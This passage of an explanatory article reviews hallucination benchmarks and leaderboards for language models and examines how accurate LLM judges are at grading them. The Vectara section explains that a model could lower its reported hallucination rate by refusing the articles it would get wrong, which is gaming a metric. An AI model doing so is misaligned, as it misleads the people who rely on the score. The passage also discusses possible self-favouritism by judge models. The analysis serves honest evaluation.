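| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
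| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

Web search halved this kind of error for Claude but barely changed it for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and that GPT cited more research papers while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. GPT-5.2 may therefore have found the right papers but been unable to read them. With web search on, a reader who checked only that each source existed would miss about three-quarters of Claude's errors and seven-eighths of GPT-5.2's.

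In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversation. This may be partly because models repeat their own mistakes. Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the faulty references in first replies to research questions reappeared later. But the questions also changed from turn to turn, and in programming the rate fell, so the rise is weak evidence that longer conversations cause more hallucination.

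A smaller experiment used 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen traces of the obscure items in training, which encourage it to guess. If the same happens with documents, questions about wholly invented names could underestimate how often a model fabricates answers about half-familiar ones.

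### Long replies on the leaderboards

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the test. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a rate of about 1% on LongFact, which covers well-documented topics. GPT-5 with thinking had a rate of 64.8% on *HalluHard*. Neither test supplies documents, but two well-known leaderboards do.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which requires long replies based only on a supplied document. The documents can have up to 32,000 tokens, although the four examples in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) have only about 900 to 2,100. That later paper describes the benchmark's second version, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge every reply. A reply counts as inaccurate if it contains even one unsupported claim or evades the request. The score is the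 average over the two judges.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. Google has a commercial interest in the ranking because it makes Gemini and owns Kaggle, which runs the evaluations.

For its hallucination leaderboard, Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Its own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When the current version of the leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were both above 10%. The website CodingFleet lists more recent second-hand figures, which it attributes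 to the leaderboard in May 2026, of 9.3% for GPT-5.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The two leaderboards treat evasion differently. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles that each model summarised. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles. If it refused to summarise 50 of those 100, its rate would fall from 10% to 5.3%. It would still appear in Vectara's chart of leading models, which requires an answer rate of 95%. On FACTS, the same refusals would count as inaccurate replies.

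Vectara also sorted its articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length. This fits the pattern in other studies, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The prompt allows summaries of up to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles can have longer summaries, with more claims that could be wrong. The longer articles may also be harder in other ways.

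*Models Ranked for Hallucinations* describes a 2024 index by Galileo, which sells an evaluation platform. Galileo tested 22 models on short, medium and long documents, up to about 100,000 tokens, and used GPT-4o to grade the replies. Most models did best on medium-length documents. But the short texts came mainly from public datasets and the longer ones from private companies, so the type of document changed along with the length.

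### A test of absent facts

Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, last updated on a commercial website in August 2026, provides a more direct measurement. It has 204 questions about a metric that the target document does not contain, with material placed at the beginning, middle and end of the model's context window. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result is not directly comparable.

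If the 204 answers are independent, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 is about 76% to 87%. Its gap to GPT-5.5 is therefore too large to be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be chance. The larger problem is that the published description mentions only absent facts, so the scores don't show how often each model refuses to answer when it shouldn't.

### How often the judges are wrong

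Cheng and colleagues checked their judges against human ratings of 320 replies. The human raters had found 252 replies fully supported by the document and 68 not fully supported. The following counts are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

| Judge | Unsupported replies caught, of 68 | Supported replies wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 |
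| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 19 | 18 |

Gemini identified about half of the unsupported replies and GPT-5 about two-thirds. Both matched human judgments less often than a judge that accepted every reply would have, so the researchers chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported replies.

With these error rates, a model whose replies were all supported would average about 78% across the two judges, and a model with an unsupported claim in every reply would average about 42%. A true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as less than 4 points in their scores. The calculation is rough because it ignores evasive replies and assumes the error rates are the same for every model. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, below the calculated minimum of 42%, so at least one of these simplifications must not hold.

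Judge errors also make the published margins of error too narrow. The 95% intervals, about two points for most models, seem to reflect only the sampling of questions. They would not account for a judge that graded one model's style more strictly than another's.

Judges can also favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues use two judges from different companies to reduce this bias, but the four highest-scoring models all come from those companies, and two of them are the judges themselves. This suggests bias but does not prove it. Several other OpenAI models scored well below Claude 4.5 Opus, so any favouritism does not apply equally to all of a company's models. Human ratings of a sample from each model would show whether the judges reject Claude's supported replies more often.

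Agreement figures from the other studies also call for caution. On more than 120 claims, the *HalluHard* judge agreed with people 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% about content. Two annotators agreed with each other 93.5% of the time about references and 92.5% about content. The claims came from only ten replies, all on research questions. The overall agreement rate doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, so it can't be used to correct the hallucination rates.

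For *CiteVQA*, the judge's average ratings on 200 samples differed from those of human experts by 0.02 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Ma and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and take this as evidence that the judge is reliable. But as with FActScore, matching averages can hide individual errors. Because the pass mark is 4, it would be more useful to know how often the judge and the experts agreed on whether a rating should be at least 4.

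Specialised detectors have problems too. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that trained detectors, including HHEM, perform poorly on a set of difficult human-labelled summaries. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors on very long contexts and found that they had ample room for improvement and that an ordinary judge model was competitive with the specialised methods.

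### Fixed answer keys or judges

Scoring against a fixed key, like RIKER's, gives the same result every time, whereas a judge's verdicts can change with a new version or even a new prompt. With what Cheng and colleagues describe as a slightly modified prompt, GPT-5 caught 46 unsupported replies instead of 19, but wrongly rejected 69 supported ones instead of 18. Scores from the old and new versions of FACTS are therefore not comparable, even for an unchanged model.

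But a fixed answer key only works when the tester can list the acceptable answers in advance, which isn't possible for summaries and other long replies. People can grade those, but slowly. The *HalluHard* annotators took around 10 hours to check about 120 claims. At that pace, checking the 4,500 claims that the judge can assess for one model would take about 375 hours.

Some designs make the judge's task easier by giving it reference answers or human annotations. The *CiteVQA* judge compares each answer with a reference answer, so it does not have to search a long document. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge as a response to the limits of detectors such as HHEM. FaithJudge shows the judge other replies about the same source, in which people have marked the errors. The poster reports much better agreement with people. However, people must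 first label several replies for every source, which would be expensive for book-length documents.

Testers could also use a fixed answer key to check the judge. They could let models answer RIKER's questions in ordinary prose, have a judge grade the replies, and compare its verdicts with the database. Repeating this at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens would show whether the judge misses more invented answers as the source gets longer. The leaderboards stop at 32,000 tokens, so they can't be used to test this.
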